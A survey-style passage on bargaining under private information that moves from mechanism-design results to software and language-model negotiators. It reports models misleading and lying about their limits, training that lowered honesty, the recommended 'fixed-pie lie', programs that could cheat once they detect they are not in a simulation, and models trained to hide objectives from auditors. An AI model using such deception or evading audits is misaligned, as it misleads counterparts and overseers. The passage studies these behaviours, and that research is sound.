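Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rules do better in this case. In any equilibrium where both sides take part willingly, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's cost by at least 1/2 on average when they trade. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average would be only 1/3. Giving up the trades with the smallest gains raises the average while losing the least total gain, and the average reaches 1/2 when the agents give up every trade with a gain below 1/4.

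Honesty alone doesn't recover the missing 5/32. Honesty is an equilibrium if the agents are asked for their true figures, can trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, and trade at a price of (*v* + *c* + 1/2)/3. But this leads to the same trades at the same prices as when the agents lie. If both agents could prove their figures, they could make every worthwhile trade and split the gain. In this example, being able to prove payoffs is therefore worth 5/32 of the possible gains.

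*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of papers showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A buyer with many rivals has little influence on the price, so it gains little by understating its value.

### Paying for honesty

The telephone auction made honest bidding each carrier's best strategy by paying the winner the second-lowest bid. A broker can apply the same idea to the sale. If the buyer's claimed value is higher than the seller's claimed cost, the broker charges the buyer that cost and pays the seller that value. Neither side's claim affects its own price, so each is honest whatever the other does. But with a value of 10 and a cost of 2, the broker collects 2 and pays out 10, losing 8. In the example with figures from 0 to 1, the broker loses 1/6 on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient rules can reduce that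 loss.

To make a profit, a broker has to prevent some trades. Its best rule in the same example is to charge the buyer *c* + 1/2 and pay the seller *v* − 1/2, so they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2. The table compares the results.

| Rules | Smallest gain that leads to a trade | Average gain from trade | Average payment by the broker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides prove their figures | any | 1/6 | none |
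| Both sides bid and split the difference | 1/4 | 9/64 | none |
| Broker pays for honesty | any | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Broker maximizes its profit | 1/2 | 1/12 | −1/24 (a profit) |

The money could instead come from the agents themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe rules by the economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieve honesty and efficiency without an outside subsidy, but some agents expect to lose money once they know their own figures. In the example, a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a cost of 1 would together lose 1/6 on average, even though neither has any reason to trade. The rules therefore work only if the agents can't leave, or if they sign up before they learn their figures.

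The *Clarke tax* applies a similar idea to group decisions. Each agent states how much it prefers one option to another, the group chooses the option with the larger total, and any agent whose statement changed the result pays a tax equal to the others' net loss. Suppose agent 1 prefers the first option by 10, while agents 2 and 3 prefer the second by 6 and 2. The group chooses the first, and agent 1 pays 8. If agent 1 preferred the first option by only 7, it could still get that option by claiming 10, but it would pay 8 for a result worth 7 to it.

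The other two agents can't receive the 8 as compensation, because if they split it, agent 2 could claim a preference of 7 instead of 6, which would raise agent 1's payment to 9 and agent 2's share from 4 to 4.5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that the money therefore has to leave the system, which wastes it. The tax also requires money or something like it, whereas the postmen could share gains by dividing up work and tossing coins.

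### Repetition and reputation

Agents that expect to meet again have another reason to be honest. Suppose the buyer and seller have a 90% chance of another sale after each one, and the seller stops dealing with a buyer it catches lying. An honest buyer gains 4 per sale and can expect nine more sales, so those sales are worth 36 to it. A lie gains it 3 now, so a 1/12 chance of discovery is enough to deter the lie without any fine.

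The prospect of future sales can deter a buyer from lying only if the seller might discover the lie. A lie about a resale contract may be exposed if the contract turns up later, but the seller may never learn anything that contradicts a lie about how much the buyer likes a painting. The seller could become suspicious of a buyer that always claims a low value, but it would then also punish buyers whose values really are low.

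An agent's reputation also depends on how its past partners feel about their deals. Gratch and colleagues recommend what they call the *fixed-pie lie*, in which the liar claims to have the same priorities as the other side. People often assume this already, so the claim is easy to believe. In simulations covering all 14,400 combinations of two agents' rankings of five issues, the liar never did worse than it would have by being honest, provided that it knew the other side's ranking. In a user study, people were more satisfied with a deal from a lying agent than with the same deal from an honest one, and a satisfied victim has no complaint to pass on to the liar's next partner.

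## What software agents can prove about their own payoffs

A person's liking for a painting leaves no record, but a program that bargains for that person may contain a line of code that sets the most it will pay at 10. The seller could then read that limit instead of taking the buyer's word for it. This helps only if the program bargains using the code the seller reads, and if the limit is what the painting is worth to the buyer.

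### Reading the code, and proving things about it

Suppose the buyer gives the seller its source code. The seller finds a limit of 10, and an equal split gives a price of 6. But the buyer could hand over a program with a limit of 4 and run a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, name this as a practical obstacle to bargaining between programs that read each other's code. They add that whoever reads the code may learn private information without revealing any in return. A seller that isn't bound to an equal split could read the limit of 10 and ask for 9.99.

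Hardware can rule out the switch of programs. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside. It can also issue an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the running program. In a protocol from *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), the agents begin by exchanging attestations. Each contains a hash (a short fingerprint of the code) that the other side looks up in a public registry. But if thousands of buyers use the same registered program, each buyer's limit has to be an input. An owner with a value of 10 can enter a limit of 4 without changing the hash.

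The protocol also uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Each offer comes with a proof that the price lies between the agent's private minimum and maximum. A buyer that entered a maximum of 4 and one that entered 10 can both prove this about an offer of 3. The proof shows that the offer is within the limits the agent was given, but not where those limits came from.

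A zero-knowledge proof would be relevant to the lie if it concerned a document that somebody else had signed. For example, a buyer could prove that it holds a rival supplier's firm offer at 4 or less without naming the supplier. This is still hard evidence of an upper limit, and the buyer doesn't have to reveal the rest of the document.

Before negotiating, the agents in the protocol run a joint computation that reveals only whether their price ranges overlap. According to *Device-Native Autonomous Agents*, this raises the success rate by 8% because agents skip hopeless negotiations. This computation, too, relies on whatever figures the agents enter. If a buyer could repeat it with different limits, the buyer could work out the seller's minimum.

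*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that cryptography doesn't disguise how an agent behaves, so the size of its concessions and the timing of its replies still reveal information about its limit. This hurts honest agents that want privacy, but it can also expose a liar. For example, a buyer that claims a limit of 4 and then accepts a price of 5 has shown that its claim was false.

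*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how a designer can use cryptography to commit to hidden rules and run them so that the agents find out if she departs from them. This addresses doubts about the designer's promises, but the agents can still make false reports.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's program

An agent that could prove everything may still have good reason to keep quiet. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries on the verge of war. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 10. Country 2 is strong with probability 1/4, in which case it would win 70% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would win 30% of the time. Only country 2 knows whether it is strong or weak.

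Country 1 makes a single offer. A weak country 2 accepts 20, which is what it expects from a war, and a strong one rejects anything below 60. If country 1 offers 60, it keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak and expects 20 from the war when country 2 is strong, an average of 65. So country 1 offers 20, and a strong country 2 fights.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more if it guessed wrong than it would gain if it guessed right, but it would attack if it knew the site. Suppose the attack would reduce country 2's payoff by 25. If country 2 allowed inspection, it would get an offer of 60 but have only 35 left after the attack, so it refuses inspection and goes to war.

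DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a program that reads the other side's program and then chooses what to reveal and what to do. Country 2's program can admit the inspectors only if country 1's program will leave the weak point alone and concede 62 to a strong country 2 or 22 to a weak one. Country 1 keeps 38 or 78, or 68 on average. There is no war, and everyone does slightly better than before.

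A weak country 2 would like to pass for a strong one and collect 62. In an earlier model by Françoise Forges, programs can respond to each other but can't verify private information, so this temptation would rule out the deal. Here the inspectors would see that country 2 is weak, so the deal doesn't rely on an unverified report and doesn't have to be incentive compatible.

The main result is a *folk theorem*, which describes every outcome possible in equilibrium. An outcome is possible if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least a floor payoff. This floor is the most the player could expect if the others shared their information with each other, told it nothing, and acted to keep its payoff down.

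In the sale where the buyer's value and the seller's cost each fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the floor is zero, since the worst either side can do to the other is refuse to trade. Splitting the gain from every worthwhile trade equally gives neither side less than that. The agents could therefore get the full average gain of 1/6, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed is impossible when nobody can verify the figures. If the buyer concealed its value, the seller's program would refuse to trade.

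The theorem assumes a lot:

- Each agent can prove its exact type, or choose to reveal nothing.
- The agents share the same initial beliefs about how likely each type is.
- Each program can respond to the others, and it binds the agent that submits it.
- The agents can all observe a random signal that they trust.

The first assumption fails for the painting. The theorem also allows too many outcomes to predict a price. Both 2.50 and 9.50 are possible equilibrium prices in the original sale, but a buyer's program that accepts only 2.50 won't trade with a seller's program that accepts only 9.50.

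In the basic version of the theorem, a program cooperates only with the exact programs it expects, so it would punish another program for even a harmless difference in code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that runs the others to see what they would do. The others may be running it in turn, and these simulations could go on forever, so each program has a small probability *ε* of disclosing and cooperating without checking. The random signal makes all the copies do so together. The rest of the time, a program discloses only to programs that disclose in return and cooperate.

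A program can't infer from the signal how deep it is in the chain of simulations. A program that could detect it was in a simulation could behave well there and cheat in the real encounter.

Cooperating without checking leaves some room for exploitation. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, a player that departs from the plan can gain at most

*u* × (1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1).

This is about 2% of *u* when *ε* is 1%, and about 23% when *ε* is 10%.

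*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical for agents. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the agents read each other's code inside a secure box. The copies report only what the agents' programs agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out a similar arrangement for selling an invention. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterward. The two sides' programs therefore bargain inside a trusted execution environment, which releases the invention only in exchange for payment and otherwise deletes everything. If the inventor could earn a fraction *α* of the invention's value by itself, it gets (1 + *α*)/2 of the value under this arrangement. For example, an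 inventor that could earn 40% by itself would get 70%.

The hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among several providers, of whom *k* would have to collude to steal it. Each colluder would gain an equal share of the secret's value and pay a penalty *C* if caught. If each provider's breach comes to light with probability *p*, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

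*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With three colluders and *p* at 1/2, the box can protect at most 21*C*. This formula assumes that the penalty applies if at least one breach is detected. But the paper introduces the formula with an inequality that uses *p*^*k*, the chance that all of them are detected, which would lower the limit to 3/7 of *C*.

A box like this would help the 4-buyer that gave up its deal rather than reveal its customer. The buyer could show its contract to the seller's program inside the box, and the box would output only the price of 3. It wouldn't help a buyer that has no evidence to show.

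### An agent built to want less

Suppose inspection works perfectly, so the seller can read the payoff function of the buyer's agent and the hardware proves that the agent acts on it. An owner that values the good at 10 sends an agent that truly values it at 4 and would refuse any higher price. The agent proves its value, pays 3 and delivers the good to the owner. The owner gains 7, whereas it would have gained 4 by sending an agent that shared the owner's payoffs.

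The agent didn't lie. The owner produced the evidence on demand, but it accurately shows that the agent valued the good at 4 when the talks began. The seller lacks evidence connecting the agent's payoffs to the owner's.

Economists have studied this kind of delegation since the 1980s. In a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, the owners of competing firms decide how to pay their managers, and each manager knows how the rival manager is paid. An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by rewarding the manager partly for sales. The manager then produces more, and the rival responds by producing less.

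For example, suppose two firms' profit per unit is 12 minus their total output. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner's pay scheme commits its manager to making 6 units, the rival does best by making 3, and the first firm earns 18. If both owners choose the best pay scheme given the other's choice, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns only 11.52. Each owner has a reason to distort its manager's goals, but both would be better off if neither did.

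Such a commitment works only if the other side can see it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the first mover's advantage. Suppose the seller expects an honest agent and its inspection is occasionally wrong. If the seller reads a limit of 4, it may conclude that it misread the code and still ask for 6. An agent whose limit really was 4 would refuse, so the owner would do better to send an honest one. Perfect inspection removes this protection, so better proof of an agent's payoffs can make it more profitable for the owner to give the agent payoffs that differ from the owner's.

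If the seller demands proof from the owner, the owner has no more reason to show a resale contract for 10 than the original buyer had, and no document records the owner's taste in paintings. A promise to share any resale proceeds would work better, because it binds the owner no matter which agent the owner sends.

The seller could also refuse to deal with the agent and wait for another. If the owner can replace its 4-agent with a 10-agent after the talks fail, the seller has good reason to hold out. The owner therefore has to prove not only the agent's payoffs but also that it can't override or replace the agent. An attestation identifies the running program, but it doesn't show that the owner has no second program ready.

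Uncertainty about the seller's cost makes an extreme agent less attractive. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 2 or 6. An honest agent gains its owner 3 on average. An agent that values the good at 4 gains 3.5, because it buys at 3 half the time and otherwise doesn't trade. An agent that values the good at just over 6 gains about 5, because it can trade with either seller. So the owner chooses a more moderate agent than before, but still not an honest one.

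If the seller's owner also manufactures payoffs, there may be no deal. A buyer's agent built to value the good at 4 and a seller's agent built to have a cost of 7 won't trade, just as claims of 4 and 7 led to no trade. This risk doesn't make honesty stable, however. If the seller's agent has a cost of 7, the buyer's owner does best with an agent that values the good at just over 7, which pays about 7 instead of the 8.50 an honest agent would pay. Any price between 2 and 10 can be stable if both owners build their agents around it, but the talks fail if they pick incompatible prices. An owner that can build its agent first, and prove to the other owner that it has done so, can take nearly all the gain from trade.

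When each owner knows only what the good is worth to itself, choosing an agent's payoff function amounts to submitting a sealed bid. If the agents split their provable gains equally, the owners are in effect bidding under the rule that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. A buyer that would have bid 0.62 under that rule instead builds an agent that values the good at 0.62, and the owners capture no more of the possible gains than they would without proving anything.

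An owner can also use a visible payoff function to earn trust. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Erlei in which human experts sold services to human customers who couldn't judge what they needed. Experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating their decisions to a language model with a codified objective that customers could see. When customers couldn't see the objectives, they trusted the models less than human experts. Unlike the buyer, who gains by showing that its agent will refuse a fair price, an owner in that market gains by showing that its agent will treat customers well.

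### Language models that bargain

A language model has no payoff function that a seller could read. Its behavior comes from billions of numerical weights and the instructions in its prompt. An attestation could establish which weights and prompt an agent is using, and the prompt might list the good's value to the buyer as 10. But the attestation wouldn't establish how the model will act on that value or report it.

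Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a can of tuna. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was worthwhile. The price was halfway between two simultaneous bids, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's rules, but the models had up to six rounds and could send a message with each bid.

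Each agent knew its own limit. Depending on the condition, both agents, one of them or neither also knew the other's limit. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew only the range it came from. Five models each played 320 games against copies of themselves, 80 in each of the four conditions.

GPT-5.2, one of the five bargaining models, also judged the conversations and was shown both limits. It rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 meant misleading claims short of a lie, and 2 meant withholding information without misleading. It also rated how readily uninformed agents believed what they couldn't check, again with 2 as the midpoint. The table shows the games in which only one side knew both limits.

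| Model | Informed seller's share of the gain | Informed buyer's share of the gain | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed agents were usually misleading but seldom told outright lies. The uninformed agents were slightly trusting, with average scores between 2.25 and 2.69. Yet the informed agents always got less than half of the gain, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts.

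Miceli-Barone and colleagues give two inconsistent explanations for this. In one passage, they say that trusting, uninformed agents made concessions that moved the price against them, but in the results these agents got the better prices. They conclude, more consistently with the data, that the informed side's claims did little to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening offers pulled the informed side towards them.

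A lie could still work in a single game. In one game where neither side was informed, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller had a loaf of bread that it could sell elsewhere for $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 would barely cover its flour and time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30. An equal split would have given a price of $1.98.

The study doesn't establish how much the models gained overall by lying, which would require a comparison with the same agents bargaining honestly. Each model bargained against a copy of itself and nearly always reached a deal, so anything extra one copy earned came out of the other's share. All five models therefore earned about half of the available gain on average, despite their different honesty scores.

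### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the share of the gain it won, or zero if there was no deal. The reward did not directly encourage lying. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and compared the trained models with the original on the same games.

The table shows the changes when only one side received training and that side knew both limits. Prices and gains are fractions of the total gain available.

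| Trained side and algorithm | Change in price | Change in its average gain | Change in its honesty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Training made both roles more profitable and less honest. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. Because it also reached far fewer deals, its gain rose less than its price.

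Much of the extra profit in these results apparently came from tougher offers rather than dishonesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained buyers without a step that converted rewards into ranks. With CISPO, honesty then fell only half as much, by 0.18 instead of 0.36, but the buyer's gain was nearly the same, at 0.33 instead of 0.37.

A demand for proof applies to claims, and an agent can ask for a high price without making any. In one game over salt, a trained seller asked for $7.00 while speaking blandly of finding a price that both sides could accept. The buyer paid $6.50, though its limit was $6.17. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found something similar in supply-chain bargaining. When the researchers removed the messages and left only numerical offers, the models kept their characteristic ways of dividing the gain. For five models, the buyer's share did not detectably change.

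Training one model as both buyer and seller against itself led to an unequal split. The model became a tougher seller than buyer and reached agreement less often. In games where only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides together captured 83% of the available gain after CISPO training, down from 90%.

The training results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The agents also had no way to prove a claim, and they couldn't build a reputation because they had no memory of earlier games.

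### What happens when models can check or disclose

Erlei and Meub ran simulations that give agents something to verify. Four GPT-5.1 "experts" compete for four GPT-5.1 customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solution is worth 10 to the customer. With no rules, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

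Under *verifiability*, customers can see which treatment they received, so experts have to charge the price for that treatment. Customers still can't tell whether it was the right one, but the prices help them judge. At prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. At 3 and 8, the expert earns more from the expensive treatment, so it recommends that treatment to everyone. If customers reason this way, they avoid experts with unequal markups, and the market's total income doubles from 12 to 24.

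The GPT-5.1 customers focused on low prices and ignored markups. In single encounters, the market mostly broke down, except when a liability rule forced experts to solve the problem or when experts were instructed to value efficiency. Over 16 rounds, most customers entered the market, but verifiability worked no better than having no rules. Experts given selfish instructions, or none, kept cheating. Like the human subjects who weren't skeptical enough about silence, the customers failed to draw the conclusion that would have protected them.

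In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether models respond to proof that disclosure is safe. Ten models each played an inventor's agent in the kind of secure environment that Stephenson and colleagues proposed. An investor's agent asked about the invention, and a judge model scored how much the reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The experiment had 2,000 runs in total.

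| What the inventor's agent knew | Average disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt said the environment was not secure | 0.303 |
| The prompt said it was secure | 0.445 |
| The prompt said it was secure, and an attestation passed | 0.468 |
| The prompt said it was secure, and an attestation failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported statement that the environment was secure raised disclosure by 0.142. A passing attestation added only 0.023 on average, though the models differed widely. After the attestation passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell sharply. All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed.

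A language model can't inspect the hardware it runs on. It has only the text in its prompt, which may falsely report that an attestation passed. The agents in Bottazzi and Park's experiment received such false reports, since they never ran in secure hardware and the attestation results were simulated. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to attestation evidence, not whether that evidence is reliable. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a sign that a model believes it is safe, which may not hold for every model.

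More information doesn't necessarily make bargaining easier. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied what the agents knew. With full information, 17 of 30 negotiations between copies of the same model reached a final offer, and 13 of those offers raised the agent's demand. With coarser information, only 5 of 30 reached a final offer, and 2 of those offers raised the demand. The information also affected which negotiations reached a final offer, so these numbers don't isolate its effect on the offers themselves. In another negotiation, between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with the least information, one agent made a false claim about cost.

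A separate concern for the owner is whether its own agent served it well. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that bargain on behalf of users, penalizes disclosing information. It shows that reaching an agreement doesn't prove that the agent represented its user faithfully.

None of these experiments gave a bargaining model a way to prove its own limit or fined it for a claim it couldn't support, so they don't show how much requiring proof would reduce the misleading claims that Miceli-Barone and colleagues observed.

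### Searching a model for a hidden goal

A seller that can't read a model's goals could hire someone to investigate them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach. They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

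In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with an automated investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country. They trained the models not to confess. The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, examined each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target model's internal workings did worse, although they helped with some models.

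The results also depended on how the models learned the behavior. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model on documents describing the behavior, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. It helped much less with models trained on examples of the behavior, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confession. An owner that wanted to hide a goal would presumably choose the training that makes a model hardest to audit.

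Even imperfect detection could in principle deter a lie. In the sale, where lying gains the buyer 3, a fine of about 2.20 is enough if an audit exposes 58% of liars, and about 5.50 is enough if it exposes 35.5%. But the investigator in *AuditBench* knew that each model had something to hide, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. If the seller fined a buyer for every such suspicion, honest buyers would pay too. A limit of 10 instead of 4 may also be harder to detect than a habit such as flattery.

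The agent whose owner built it to value the good at 4 has no hidden goal, so a perfect audit would not catch it either, and the seller would have to investigate the owner.
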